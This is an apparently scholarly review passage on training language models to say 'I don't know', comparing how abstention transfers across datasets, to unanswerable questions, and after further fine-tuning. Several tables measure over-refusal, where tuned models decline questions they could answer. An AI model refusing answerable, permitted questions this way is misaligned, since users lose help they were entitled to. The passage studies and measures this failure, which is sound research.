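Zhang and colleagues called refusal a "meta-skill" because their tuned models also declined questions from subjects and datasets that weren't in the training data. But a model can decline many unfamiliar questions without picking out the ones it can't answer. If the skill carries over, a tuned model should decline about the same share of the questions it can't answer as it did in-domain, without declining a larger share of those it can.

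### New subjects in the same format

ParaRel covers 31 types of fact, such as citizenship and place of birth. Zhang and colleagues trained on 15 of them and kept the other 16 for the out-of-domain test. They also held back half of MMLU's 57 subjects. These tests are mild because the new questions look much like the old ones.

With replacement labels, LLaMA-7B answered 44.11% of the in-domain ParaRel questions but only 28.07% of the out-of-domain ones. Its choices were still informed. The untuned model got 63.09% of the chosen questions right, compared with 34.44% of all the out-of-domain questions. The same figures also give the share of known questions that the tuned model declined, where "known" means that the untuned model answered correctly:

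known questions declined = 1 − (answer rate × untuned accuracy on chosen questions) / (untuned accuracy on all questions)

For LLaMA-7B on the new types of fact, this is 1 − (0.2807 × 0.6309)/0.3444, or 49%. A similar calculation gives the share of unknown questions the model declined.

| Replacement labels | Known declined, in-domain | Known declined, out-of-domain | Unknown declined, in-domain | Unknown declined, out-of-domain |
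|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, OpenLLaMA-3B | 12% | 37% | 80% | 69% |
| ParaRel, LLaMA-7B | 16% | 49% | 80% | 84% |
| ParaRel, LLaMA-13B | 17% | 40% | 84% | 86% |
| MMLU, OpenLLaMA-3B | 95% | 97% | 94% | 98% |
| MMLU, LLaMA-7B | 85% | 82% | 92% | 89% |
| MMLU, LLaMA-13B | 43% | 37% | 68% | 65% |

On ParaRel, the two larger models declined slightly more of the unknown questions out of domain than in domain, but two to three times as many of the known ones, so most of the added refusals were over-refusals. OpenLLaMA-3B declined fewer of the unknown questions out of domain and more of the known ones.

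On MMLU, LLaMA-13B discriminated about as well on new subjects as on those it was trained on, which is the best support for the meta-skill claim in the original experiments. The MMLU training set already mixed nearly 30 subjects, which may have made it harder for the model to tie "I don't know" to any one of them. OpenLLaMA-3B had no skill to transfer. It answered 2.41% of the out-of-domain MMLU questions, and the untuned model got 27.27% of those right, compared with 25.44% of the full out-of-domain set. OpenLLaMA-3B answered only about 220 questions, so that difference could easily be chance.

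The padding results are mixed too. Out of domain, padding had a higher average precision than ordinary tuning in four of six comparisons:

| Out-of-domain average precision | Padding | Ordinary tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, OpenLLaMA-3B | 69.41 | 68.42 |
| ParaRel, LLaMA-7B | 74.61 | 78.08 |
| ParaRel, LLaMA-13B | 77.30 | 64.12 |
| MMLU, OpenLLaMA-3B | 24.75 | 26.08 |
| MMLU, LLaMA-7B | 68.69 | 66.38 |
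| MMLU, LLaMA-13B | 77.41 | 67.38 |

The two large gains both belong to LLaMA-13B. Since average precision also rises with accuracy, they may not come entirely from better judgment.

Calibration results show the change in confidence more directly. After R-Tuning-U, which also uses padding, LLaMA-7B had an average confidence of 71% on in-domain ParaRel questions and got 65% right. On new types of fact, its confidence rightly fell, to 56%, but not by enough, because its accuracy fell to 43%. From in-domain to new questions, its calibration error rose from 0.057 to 0.132 on ParaRel but stayed at about 0.09 on MMLU. So the model trained with padding was too confident on new types of fact, whereas the one trained with replacement was too cautious.

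Zhang and colleagues also reported that their compromise method, which trains on whichever loss is smaller, did worse than plain replacement out of domain. With LLaMA-7B, the compromise model was less accurate than the replacement model on the ParaRel questions it answered (55.52% against 69.54%), but it answered more of them (49.15% against 28.07%). Their scores on THS, where random abstention scores zero, were almost level at 15.8 and 15.0. With LLaMA-13B, the compromise model scored slightly higher, at 22.1 against 19.2.

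### The HaluEval test

In a harder test, Zhang and colleagues trained on a mixture of five datasets and tested on a sixth, the question-answering part of HaluEval, which supplies a short passage with each question. Compared with ordinary tuning, padding raised average precision from 72.11 to 73.85 for OpenLLaMA-3B, from 76.22 to 77.17 for LLaMA-7B, and from 75.73 to 80.36 for LLaMA-13B.

HaluEval is not entirely new to these models, because its question-answering part comes from HotpotQA and their training mixture included 10,000 HotpotQA questions. The gains on HaluEval are still small.

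Zhang and colleagues concluded that training on more datasets strengthens the meta-skill of abstention. However, they report no HaluEval results for models trained on a single dataset, and they would need that comparison to support the conclusion.

### From MMLU to school science

Abstention carried over well when the CRaFT and GRAIT teams tested their MMLU-trained models on ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 multiple-choice questions from school science exams. In the table, the GRAIT rows come from Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, and the other rows come from Zhu, Ma and colleagues. The abstention rates are 100 minus the percentages of correct and wrong answers.

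| Trained on MMLU | Abstained, MMLU | Abstained, ARC | THS, MMLU | THS, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, correctness only | 15.9% | 6.1% | 11.3 | 11.1 |
| Llama 2, CRaFT | 19.7% | 9.4% | 12.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama 2, GRAIT | 29.4% | 18.3% | 20.1 | 24.2 |
| Llama 3, correctness only | 14.5% | 4.4% | 20.4 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3, CRaFT | 37.1% | 13.2% | 34.0 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3, GRAIT | 42.7% | 21.1% | 36.4 | 34.3 |

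The untuned models made fewer errors on ARC than on MMLU, so the tuned models should have abstained less on ARC, and they did. GRAIT cut Llama 3's error rate from 19.5% to 8.7% but also lowered its accuracy from 80.6% to 70.2%. When told to say "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, the untuned models scored only 2.6 for Llama 2 and 5.6 for Llama 3.

The choice of training questions mattered more on ARC than on MMLU. When Zhu, Jiang and colleagues trained Llama 3 with borderline known questions instead of the clearest ones, it still scored a THS of 12.9 on MMLU but only −0.2 on ARC. So a model that abstains usefully on familiar material can do no better than chance on a similar exam.

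### From trivia to real searches

The results are much worse for models trained on TriviaQA and tested on Natural Questions. The untuned models got about 60 to 70% of these questions wrong, so a tuned model should abstain more often on them than on TriviaQA.

| Trained on TriviaQA | Abstained, TriviaQA | Abstained, Natural Questions | THS, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, all weights, correctness only | 40.4% | 56.2% | 4.7 |
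| Llama 2, all weights, CRaFT | 48.6% | 61.8% | 6.5 |
| Llama 3, all weights, correctness only | 41.4% | 57.2% | −0.1 |
| Llama 3, all weights, CRaFT | 45.6% | 53.5% | 0.4 |
| Llama 2, LoRA, correctness only | 11.9% | 16.5% | −2.2 |
| Llama 2, LoRA, CRaFT | 24.1% | 11.3% | 1.5 |
| Llama 2, LoRA, GRAIT | 38.0% | 29.5% | 0.6 |
| Llama 3, LoRA, correctness only | 15.1% | 0.0% | −25.6 |
| Llama 3, LoRA, CRaFT | 14.5% | 15.4% | −12.0 |
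| Llama 3, LoRA, GRAIT | 26.4% | 39.3% | −4.4 |

(The −2.2 and 0.6 follow from the published accuracy and error rates. The *GRAIT* paper prints −0.22 and 0.00, apparently by mistake.)

A plain instruction to admit ignorance scored 5.0 with Llama 3, better than any tuned version. With Llama 2, the instruction scored about 5, and only CRaFT with all weights trained did better.

The most striking failure is Llama 3 with LoRA and correctness-only labels. It abstained on 15% of TriviaQA questions but on none of the harder set, where it got three quarters of the questions wrong. The zero may not be exact, because the correct and wrong answers of a closely related variant add up to 100.6%, but the model clearly answered almost every question in that set.

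Zhu, Ma and colleagues used LoRA only for multiple choice, so their results alone can't separate the effects of dataset and training method. But GRAIT, which used LoRA throughout, still scored 34.3 on ARC and −4.4 on Natural Questions with Llama 3, so the difference isn't due only to the use of LoRA.

A low THS can also mean that tuning made the answers worse, and this seems to have happened here. After ordinary tuning of all its weights on TriviaQA, Llama 3 answered 21.0% of Natural Questions correctly and 48.5% wrongly. With correctness-only labels, it answered 17.2% correctly and 25.6% wrongly. The labels thus reduced correct answers by about 4 percentage points and wrong answers by about 23, which is far better than withholding answers at random. Llama 2 with LoRA shows the same pattern, with correct answers down 0.6 points and wrong answers down 15.9.

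So some ability to choose which questions to decline carried over to the new dataset. But the tuned model was right on only 40.2% of the questions it chose to answer, while the untuned Llama 3 answered 40.3% of all the questions correctly. The benefit of abstaining only offset the damage that tuning did to the model's answers.

### Narrow and broad training questions

An and Xu trained on ParaRel and tested on three other datasets, including SciQ, a collection of science exam questions. They call their combined F1 score reliability. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B after R-Tuning, and for the untuned model when its prompt included examples of refusing. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores on the assumption that the tuned model correctly answered no questions that the untuned one had missed. This assumption is least likely to hold in-domain, so the 14%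 is a rough estimate.

| Test | R-Tuning | Prompt with refusal examples | Known questions declined | Unknown questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (in-domain) | 79.0 | 63.2 | 14% | 75% |
| TriviaQA | 49.5 | 44.5 | 51% | 73% |
| Natural Questions | 43.5 | 53.0 | 56% | 75% |
| SciQ | 39.5 | 54.5 | 71% | 81% |

The model declined roughly three quarters of the unknown questions wherever it was tested, but the number of known questions it declined varied, as in the original ParaRel experiments. On SciQ, it answered 14.6% of the questions correctly, down from 65.3% before tuning. Looking only at unknown questions would make abstention seem to have carried over perfectly.

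A broader training set seems to help. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, from the same laboratory, Llama 3 8B trained by R-Tuning on TriviaQA had a reliability of 58.7 on Natural Questions and 63.5 on SciQ, both much higher than after training on ParaRel. TriviaQA's questions vary far more in topic and wording than ParaRel's, which would make it harder for a model to learn a narrow cue. But the two studies also used different training settings and judged answers differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

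Even with the broader data, R-Tuning didn't clearly beat a simple instruction to abstain when uncertain. On Natural Questions, both scored 58.7 with Llama 3. On SciQ, R-Tuning scored 63.5 and the instruction 10.4, mainly because the instructed model hardly ever abstained. With Qwen3 8B, the two methods scored within two points of each other on both datasets. Keeping only the training questions farthest from the probe's boundary raised R-Tuning's out-of-domain scores by about five points with Llama 3 and by at most three with Qwen3.

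The same paper has a more encouraging result for questions that came with a passage containing the answer. A question counted as unknown if the model failed to extract it, so the test measured whether a model that had learned to abstain when it couldn't recall an answer would also abstain when it couldn't find one in a passage. Before tuning, the model answered 71.2% correctly and 28.8% wrongly. After R-Tuning, it answered 61.0% correctly and 11.8% wrongly, for a THS of about 32, compared with about 14 for the plain instruction.

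### Does reinforcement learning transfer better?

An and Xu found that models trained by reinforcement learning kept much more of their reliability on new datasets than models trained by supervised tuning. The fairest comparison is between two methods that both took their training signal from semantic entropy. Llama 3's score fell from 76.6 on ParaRel to 47.7 on TriviaQA with supervised tuning, but only from 73.9 to 65.0 with reinforcement learning. Their own method, FiSCoRe, scored 74.3 in-domain and 70.8 on TriviaQA. After FiSCoRe training, the model still answered 61.7% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 26.3% after R-Tuning.

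Reinforcement learning had the opposite effect on transfer in a study of questions about time. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) used TimeQA, which pairs long passages with questions such as "Who was the spouse of Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967?" She had divorced in 1965, so the right response is "No Answer". This label marks questions that have no answer, regardless of what the model knows, so the study tests a slightly different skill from the one R-Tuning teaches.

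After supervised tuning on the easier TimeQA questions, Qwen2.5 7B's abstention carried over best to SQuAD, which also pairs questions with passages. Correct abstentions on SQuAD rose from 193 to 1,062 out of 1,531, and false ones rose from 19 to 330. On two multiple-choice datasets, most of the additional abstentions were mistakes. On MMLU, correct abstentions rose from 17 to 42 and false ones from 60 to 92. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation, correct abstentions rose from 7 to 33 and false ones from 44 to 134.

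After reinforcement learning on the same questions, the smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B almost stopped abstaining. On SQuAD, its correct abstentions fell from 1,266 to 11 and its false ones from 1,047 to 4. So reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee transfer. The two studies' results may differ because of what each one rewarded.

### What can unfamiliar training examples explain?

Researchers have measured transfer more often than they have explained it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes how training data changes abstention during realistic fine-tuning as underexplored. An explanation could start with the "blind guess" that Kang and colleagues expect a tuned model to fall back on when a question is unfamiliar. With the usual cross-entropy loss, this guess gives each response a probability equal to its share of the labels among unfamiliar training examples. If 80 of 100 unfamiliar examples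 are labeled "I don't know", that response gets a probability of 80%.

This explains OpenLLaMA-3B's behavior on MMLU well. The untuned model did no better than chance, so nearly every question was unfamiliar, but lucky guesses would have put about a fifth of them in the known set. The tuned model would then default to "I don't know" with a probability of roughly 80%. If it always gave its most probable response, it would abstain on almost every question, and OpenLLaMA-3B did decline at least 94% of both known and unknown questions.

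The theory also fits the steady abstention on unknown questions in An and Xu's experiments. A fact missing from the weights is missing no matter which dataset the question comes from, so the same default should apply.

It explains less about the rise in over-refusal. Kang and colleagues deliberately tested only questions from the same source as the training data, to separate unfamiliar facts from unfamiliar kinds of question. A question from a new dataset can be of an unfamiliar kind even when the fact it covers is familiar. They note that neural networks without pretraining drift toward a constant output as inputs move away from the training data. If fine-tuned language models do something similar, a question in a new style might trigger "I don't know" even when the model has the answer. That would account for the results after training on ParaRel, but none of these studies tested it directly.

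Llama 3's failure to abstain on Natural Questions after LoRA training is harder to reconcile with the theory. "I don't know" was the answer in four fifths of its training examples, and the untuned model got 60% of the test questions wrong. Many of those questions must have been unfamiliar, yet the model answered them. It may have learned to abstain based on some feature of TriviaQA rather than on unfamiliarity.

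With reinforcement learning, a model's default is whichever response earns the highest average reward on unfamiliar examples. This may explain why the model trained by Zhou and colleagues stopped abstaining. They gave up to 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a correct abstention and 0 for a mistake, and only 12.4% of the easier training questions had no answer. If a model can't tell which questions those are, abstaining earns 0.124 points on average. Answering earns 0.876 × 2 × p, where p is the model's chance of being right on a question that has an answer. Answering therefore earns more on average whenever p is above about 7%. Partial credit for nearly correct answers lowers that threshold.

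When Zhou and colleagues raised the share of unanswerable questions to 50%, the model abstained on everything. At that share, abstaining earns 0.5 points on average and answering earns p, the model's chance of being right, so without partial credit, answering would score higher only if the model was right more than half the time.

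## Does learning "I don't know this fact" teach a model to spot questions with no answer?

Most of the transfer tests so far used answerable questions, so a model only had to judge whether it knew the answers. Recognizing that a question has no answer is a different task. A model asked why mice can catch cats may know plenty about both animals, but it should object to the premise. Ren and colleagues found that the two abilities don't always go together. Training on facts a model doesn't know could still carry over if it makes the model generally more willing to say that it has no supported answer.

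### The original R-Tuning tests

Zhang and colleagues tested their tuned models on three sets of unanswerable questions. FalseQA has 2,365 questions that contradict common sense, including the one about mice. NEC has 2,078 questions about invented concepts, such as the typical lifespan of a "Leogoteo" in the wild. The third set is the 1,032 unanswerable questions in SelfAware, which mostly concern opinions, philosophy, the future or unsettled science. The prompt for the untuned and ordinarily tuned models included permission to refuse. Each range below covers OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B.

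| Refused | Untuned | Ordinary tuning | Padding | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 9–24% | 2–18% | 87–97% | 98–99% |
| NEC | 2–7% | 1–21% | 96–99% | 99.5–99.9% |
| SelfAware, unanswerable part | 17–28% | 5–35% | 91–97% | 99–99.7% |

A blanket refusal would score just as well, since the tests had no answerable questions.

The wording of the labels is another reason for doubt. Zhang and colleagues took their stock replacement replies from the SelfAware paper, so phrases such as "There is no scientific evidence" and "It is difficult to predict" suit SelfAware's questions well. But the model learned to give the same replies to ordinary factual questions, so a fitting reply to a question about the future doesn't show that the model has distinguished a question with no answer from one whose answer it doesn't know.

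The results also only partly fit the idea that tuned models abstain when a question is unfamiliar. That would explain the high refusal rate on NEC, since an invented animal should be as unfamiliar as a forgotten fact, but not the nearly equal rate on FalseQA, where many of the concepts are familiar. With padding, all three models did refuse slightly less on FalseQA than on NEC, by 2 to 8 points.

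### The missing controls

To show transfer, Zhang and colleagues would have needed to pair the unanswerable questions with similar ones that the untuned model could already answer. For FalseQA, a natural match would be "Why can cats catch mice?" For NEC, it would be a question about the lifespan of a familiar real animal.

SelfAware's answerable questions could serve as controls. They come from three existing datasets and were chosen for their similarity to the unanswerable ones. About 71% are from SQuAD and HotpotQA, which normally supply a passage with each question. Without the passage, a model may not know the answer, so a fair test would first have to separate the questions whose answers the model knows from the rest. At least one reference answer, "rain forest" for Nigeria's northernmost climate, also looks wrong.

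*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) and *Abstain-R1*, two later studies of abstention training, also reported SelfAware results only for the unanswerable questions. Results in *Abstain-R1* show that a high score on these questions may mean little. With a prompt that invited it to say "I don't know", the untuned Qwen2.5 3B Instruct declined 82.3% of them. On a broader test with the same prompt, it declined only 9.4% of the unanswerable questions but 18.8% of the answerable ones.

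### From missing facts to missing documents

Many systems search for relevant documents and put them in the prompt. If the search fails, the documents don't help the model answer the question. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* tested whether R-Tuning prepares a model for this, using the replacement version on Qwen2.5 7B. It also tested in-context fine-tuning, which puts documents in the training prompts. In the variant shown below, all the training documents were irrelevant, and the model was trained to give the correct answer if it knew it from memory and to say "I don't know" otherwise.

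The researchers sorted the test questions by whether the untuned model could answer them without documents, and about half counted as known. The table shows the percentage of known questions and of unknown questions that each model refused, calculated from the published rates.

| Known / unknown questions refused | No documents | Ten irrelevant documents | One relevant, nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
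| Untuned | 0% / 5% | 36% / 37% | 0% / 0% |
| R-Tuning | 11% / 28% | 68% / 76% | 7% / 7% |
| In-context fine-tuning | 4% / 17% | 27% / 58% | 17% / 29% |

Given ten irrelevant documents, the untuned model refused known and unknown questions at almost the same rate. R-Tuning raised both rates by more than 30 points, but the gap between them was only 8 points. By this measure, it mostly made the model refuse more. In-context fine-tuning did much better, with a gap of 31 points.

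But the study assumes that the model should fall back on memory when the documents don't help. A company that wants answers only from its own documents would prefer the model to abstain on every question in the middle column, known or not. For that purpose, the useful measure is how much more often the model refuses when no document is relevant. The R-Tuned model refused 72% of all questions when every document was irrelevant and 7% when one was relevant. For the untuned model, the figures were 36% and 0%. So R-Tuning made the model respond more strongly to missing evidence, even though it was trained to recognize facts it didn't know. In-context fine-tuning did worse by this measure, with refusal rates of 42% and 23%.

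R-Tuning therefore taught the model something that transferred, but not the skill it was meant to teach. The tuned model responded to whether the prompt contained the answer and made little use of what it could recall. It also did slightly worse when given one relevant document, answering correctly or properly refusing 83.0% of the time, compared with 86.3% for the untuned model.

### One model, six kinds of question

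If spotting unanswerable questions were a single skill, a model that was good at one kind should be good at the others. Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench partly to test many kinds. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, as well as answerable ones. The researchers sorted the datasets into six kinds and ran 20 models on them. None of the six covers facts that one particular model happens to lack, so the benchmark mainly tests whether models notice problems with the question.

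The results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had ordinary instruction tuning but no R-Tuning, vary a great deal:

| Kind of question | Example | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Stale | The current audience score of the latest season of a television series | 95% |
| Unclear intent | "when is the last time we missed the ncaa tournament?" | 82% |
| Answer unknown | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | 79% |
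| Subjective | Who is the most innovative living inventor? | 73% |
| Missing context | Betty and James see a college counselor. Who wants to study science? | 69% |
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? | 53% |

The results also vary within a single kind of unanswerable question. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of the missing-context questions by deleting everything before the final sentence of a math or science problem. Llama abstained on 91% of those made from grade-school word problems, but only 53% of those made from graduate-level science questions. One of the stripped word problems is just the question of how many bolts "it" takes, which is obviously incomplete. The stripped science questions are multiple-choice, and the options may give enough context to make a guess seem reasonable.

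Here, a reply also counts as abstaining if it corrects a false premise and then answers the corrected question, or if it offers several views on a subjective question. A language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues report that most models rarely abstained on answerable questions, so blanket refusal would not explain the high scores. But the judge's prompt included the correct label for each question, which may have biased its verdicts toward that label.

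Other models have different weak points. In *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025), the models did worst on questions with missing context, with an accuracy of 17% to 42%, compared with 64% to 72% on questions with unknown answers. A method tested in the same study, which works at the time of answering and needs no fine-tuning, added 7 to 26 points on missing context but only 6 to 9 on unknown answers.

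In AbstentionBench's closest thing to a transfer experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues compared the Llama 3.1 base model with versions of Tülu 3 released after each stage of training. Supervised tuning and preference training improved abstention on most kinds of question, but made it worse on questions with missing context, with a sharp drop during supervised tuning. Tülu's training data included examples from CoCoNot, which covers several kinds of question, including those with false premises, unknown answers or subjective answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the data had too few examples of missing context. If so, learning to decline several other kinds of question was not enough to teach this one. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, though, because each stage changed much more than the examples of abstention. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found a similar pattern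 in probes of the network's internal activations, which transfer well between datasets whose questions are unanswerable for the same reason and less reliably when the reasons differ.

### From incomplete math problems to other questions

Song and colleagues trained in the opposite direction, starting from defective questions. They used reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition math problems, 10% of which they replaced with unanswerable versions. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these by deleting a condition, making one vague, adding an impossible one, or otherwise spoiling the problem. In a hand-checked sample, 87% of its changes worked. The model being trained got a point for answering an intact problem correctly or for saying "I don't know" to a spoiled one.

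Mixing altered problems in with the intact ones during training raised abstention on SelfAware's unanswerable questions from 1% to 94% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 1% to 70% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Song and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge well beyond math. But all their answerable test questions were math problems. Accuracy on these mostly fell by five points or less, so the models were not refusing math problems indiscriminately, but they may have been refusing factual questions that way.

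Results from the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, give some reason to suspect a broader change. After training, it abstained on only 1% of spoiled math problems, yet its abstention on SelfAware rose from 16% to 35%. That increase can't have come from learning to spot spoiled math problems, because the model had barely learned to do so.

The *Abstain-R1* experiments include the missing controls. They trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct in two stages, starting with supervised training on 4,600 examples from 12 of AbstentionBench's sources. The second stage was reinforcement learning on Song and colleagues' math problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. The model lost a point for abstaining on an answerable problem and gained 0.3 points for abstaining on an unanswerable one, plus another 0.7 if it correctly explained what was wrong.

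The main test, Abstain-Test, has about 2,900 questions from the same 12 sources and from held-out math problems, so the full model had already trained on every kind of question in it. A version that skipped the supervised stage is more informative because it trained only on math.

| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | Abstained, unanswerable | Abstained, answerable | Abstained and explained the problem correctly |
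|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 9.4% | 18.8% | 0.6% |
| Five math examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 23.2% | 44.4% |
| Supervised stage only | 51.9% | 17.3% | 37.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on math only | 65.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% |
| Both stages | 68.1% | 20.4% | 55.1% |

The model trained only on math abstained far more on unanswerable questions and less on answerable ones, so it was not refusing indiscriminately. It even told the two kinds of question apart better than the model with supervised training on the test's sources.

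Could the math questions in the test account for all of this? The published results by subject imply that math makes up about a third of Abstain-Test. Suppose the math-only model abstained on every unanswerable math question. The share of other unanswerable questions it declined, x, would then satisfy

0.33 × 100% + 0.67 × x = 65.1%

so x is about 48%, and it must be higher if the model missed any of the math questions. By the same reasoning, it abstained on at most 19% of the answerable questions outside math, even if it never wrongly declined a math problem. For the untuned model, the corresponding figures outside math are 11% and 26%. So the ability to discriminate did carry over to new subjects.

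Transfer to new kinds of defect is less certain. Six of the ten sources outside math are made up of questions with missing context, which is also the most obvious defect in the math training. If the model declined all of those and nothing else, it would exceed 48%. The math-only model also correctly explained only about one in eight of its proper abstentions. It may have recognized that something was wrong without identifying what, or it may have learned too little about writing explanations, since it was rewarded for them rarely and under strict criteria.

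Much of the gain may come from showing the model that abstaining is an option. Putting five math problems in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 9.4% to 59.2%. Unlike reinforcement learning, this didn't reduce unnecessary abstention.

Some kinds of question remained hard even after direct training on them. Each pair of figures in the table gives the rate before training and after both stages.

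| Test questions | Abstained, unanswerable | Abstained, answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Math, mostly spoiled problems | 6% → 69% | 5% → 0.4% |
| Reading comprehension | 3% → 76% | 24% → 29% |
| Medical cases | 0% → 53% | 5% → 11% |
| Fact-checking, with false premises | 12% → 73% | 47% → 50% |
| General knowledge | 21% → 59% | 22% → 39% |
| Moral dilemmas | 8% → 31% | 0% → 8% |

On false premises, the trained model declined 73% of the defective questions but also half of the sound ones.

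The full model's results on multiple-choice questions from outside its training sources were mixed. On PopQA, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 35.8% to 60.6%, while abstention on answerable ones rose only from 8.6% to 12.0%. On questions about Carnatic music, the two rates rose by similar amounts, 5.8 and 3.5 points respectively, and on MMLU neither rose.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) studies reasoning models using grade-school math problems paired with versions that lack one variable, and a sample of AbstentionBench balanced across the reasons to abstain. This design is suited to separating narrow gains from broad ones.

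### Which combinations have researchers tested?

The table compares training on missing facts with training on spoiled math problems. A gap means that no experiment in this section tested that combination.

| Tested on | Trained on missing facts | Trained on spoiled math problems |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | Discriminates in-domain, with more over-refusal on many new datasets | Gap |
| Missing context | Refused 72% with no relevant document, 7% with one | Discriminates in a mixed test that consists mainly of this kind |
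| False premises | Refused 87–99%, no answerable controls | Part of the same mixed test, no separate result |
| Invented entities | Refused 96–99.9%, no answerable controls | Gap |
| No known or agreed answer | Refused 91–99.7%, no answerable controls | Refused 35–99%, no answerable controls |

To fill these gaps, researchers need to train on some kinds of unanswerable question and hold others back for testing. *Semantic Flip* (2026) does this for models that answer questions about indoor video. Its training questions have vague references, false premises or subjective answers. The test adds questions about information that isn't available and requests that can't be carried out, neither of which appears in training. The same design would suit text-only models if it also included closely matched answerable questions for each kind.

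## Does trained abstention survive a changed prompt or further training?

Even after a model learns to decline the right questions, a new prompt or another round of fine-tuning can affect how it responds to them.

### Removing the instruction to abstain

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on trivia and math questions, with a quarter of the math problems unanswerable. A correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0.1 and a wrong answer earned 0. In one experiment, only half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. None of the test prompts included that instruction, and accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero.

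Since half of the training prompts had lacked the instruction too, the model failed on a kind of prompt it had trained on. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward responses the model produces. If the model never said "I don't know" without being told to, it was never rewarded for doing so. But Wang and colleagues don't report how often it abstained during training. They also don't name the model or the test set, or give the score with the instruction, so the size of the drop is unknown.

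R-Tuning avoids this obstacle because its training examples include the expression of doubt and no instruction to abstain, so the zero is weak evidence about R-Tuning. But padding relies on a fixed follow-up question, and a model trained with it might not express doubt when that question is missing.

A changed prompt can also make models abstain more. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models logic problems whose conclusions were all either true or false. When "Unknown" was added as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points. Using an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" as the third option had nearly the same effect, and one response described "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

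Without the third option, the models got about 66% of those questions right. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could have answered them. But a model that knew 32% of the answers and guessed between the two options on the rest would also score 66%, so many of the abstentions may have reflected real uncertainty.

### How learning new facts erodes abstention

Ordinary fine-tuning can stop a model from abstaining even when the new data contains no questions about what the model doesn't know. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tuned two chat models on invented contracts, invented authors or recent news. They asked the models 187 questions about other invented things, such as the rules of a nonexistent sport. The original models said they didn't know the answers, and human raters judged whether the tuned models still said so.

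| Abstained after learning contracts / authors / news | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| LoRA | 0% / 13% / 0% | 5% / 15% / 6% |
| R-Tuning | 1% / 2% / 0% | 5% / 19% / 7% |
| Abstention examples mixed in | 81% / 49% / 65% | 64% / 73% / 78% |
| SEAT | 95% / 98% / 98% | 100% / 99% / 100% |

Every method taught the new facts almost perfectly. The study used R-Tuning only as an alternative way to adapt the original chat models, so the R-Tuning row doesn't show whether abstention taught by R-Tuning survives later training. The raters' test may also have been unfair to R-Tuning, because the study used padding, which makes the model write an answer before expressing doubt.

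Shen and colleagues plotted the models' final-layer activations along the directions in which activations for questions about invented things varied most. Before tuning, well-known facts were clearly separate from the invented contracts and authors. After full fine-tuning on the contracts, all three groups overlapped, although the model had not been trained on the invented authors. LoRA also reduced the separation.

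In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, however, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a probe trained on the original Llama 3.1 8B could still distinguish false-premise questions from sound ones after the model had undergone ordinary fine-tuning. The two findings are compatible because a probe is trained to find the direction that best separates the groups, and a plot of a few other directions can miss it.

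### How SEAT preserves abstention

SEAT (Sparse Entity-Aware Tuning) has two components. The first, sparse updating, freezes a random 80% of the weights, which limits how far the activations can drift on unrelated questions.

The second component, entity perturbation, makes a copy of each training example with the subject's name replaced by a random one. Suppose the model is learning the address of an invented company called Wnzatj SAS. The copy asks for the address of a different invented company, and the original model would say it had no information. SEAT penalizes the tuned model for departing from the original model's response to the copy:

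L = L(new facts) + γ · KL(p_original ‖ p_tuned)

The KL divergence measures how far the tuned model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's, and γ, set to 1, controls the size of the penalty. Suppose the original model gives the first word of an abstention a probability of 0.9 and a street number 0.1. If tuning reverses these, the penalty is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.76

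If the probabilities stay the same, the penalty is zero.

When Llama 3 learned the contracts, sparse updating alone preserved abstention on 80.6% of the test questions, entity perturbation alone on 63.0%, and the two together on 95.4%. SEAT doesn't seem to have caused widespread over-refusal. The SEAT-tuned models correctly answered 99.1% of a set of well-known factual questions. Those questions are easy, but Llama 3's TriviaQA score also rose, from 51.0% to 57.6%.

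### Repairing a model that has stopped abstaining

Shi and colleagues tried to restore abstention after tuning Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA or on medical exam questions. With refusal-aware tuning, their measure of honesty rebounded after only 60 updates. But their results on answerable questions suggest that much of the recovery came from the model refusing questions indiscriminately. The table shows how much more often the model refused unanswerable questions than answerable ones, averaged over five tests.

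| Gap in refusal rates, in points | After HotpotQA | After medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 31.1 | 34.6 |
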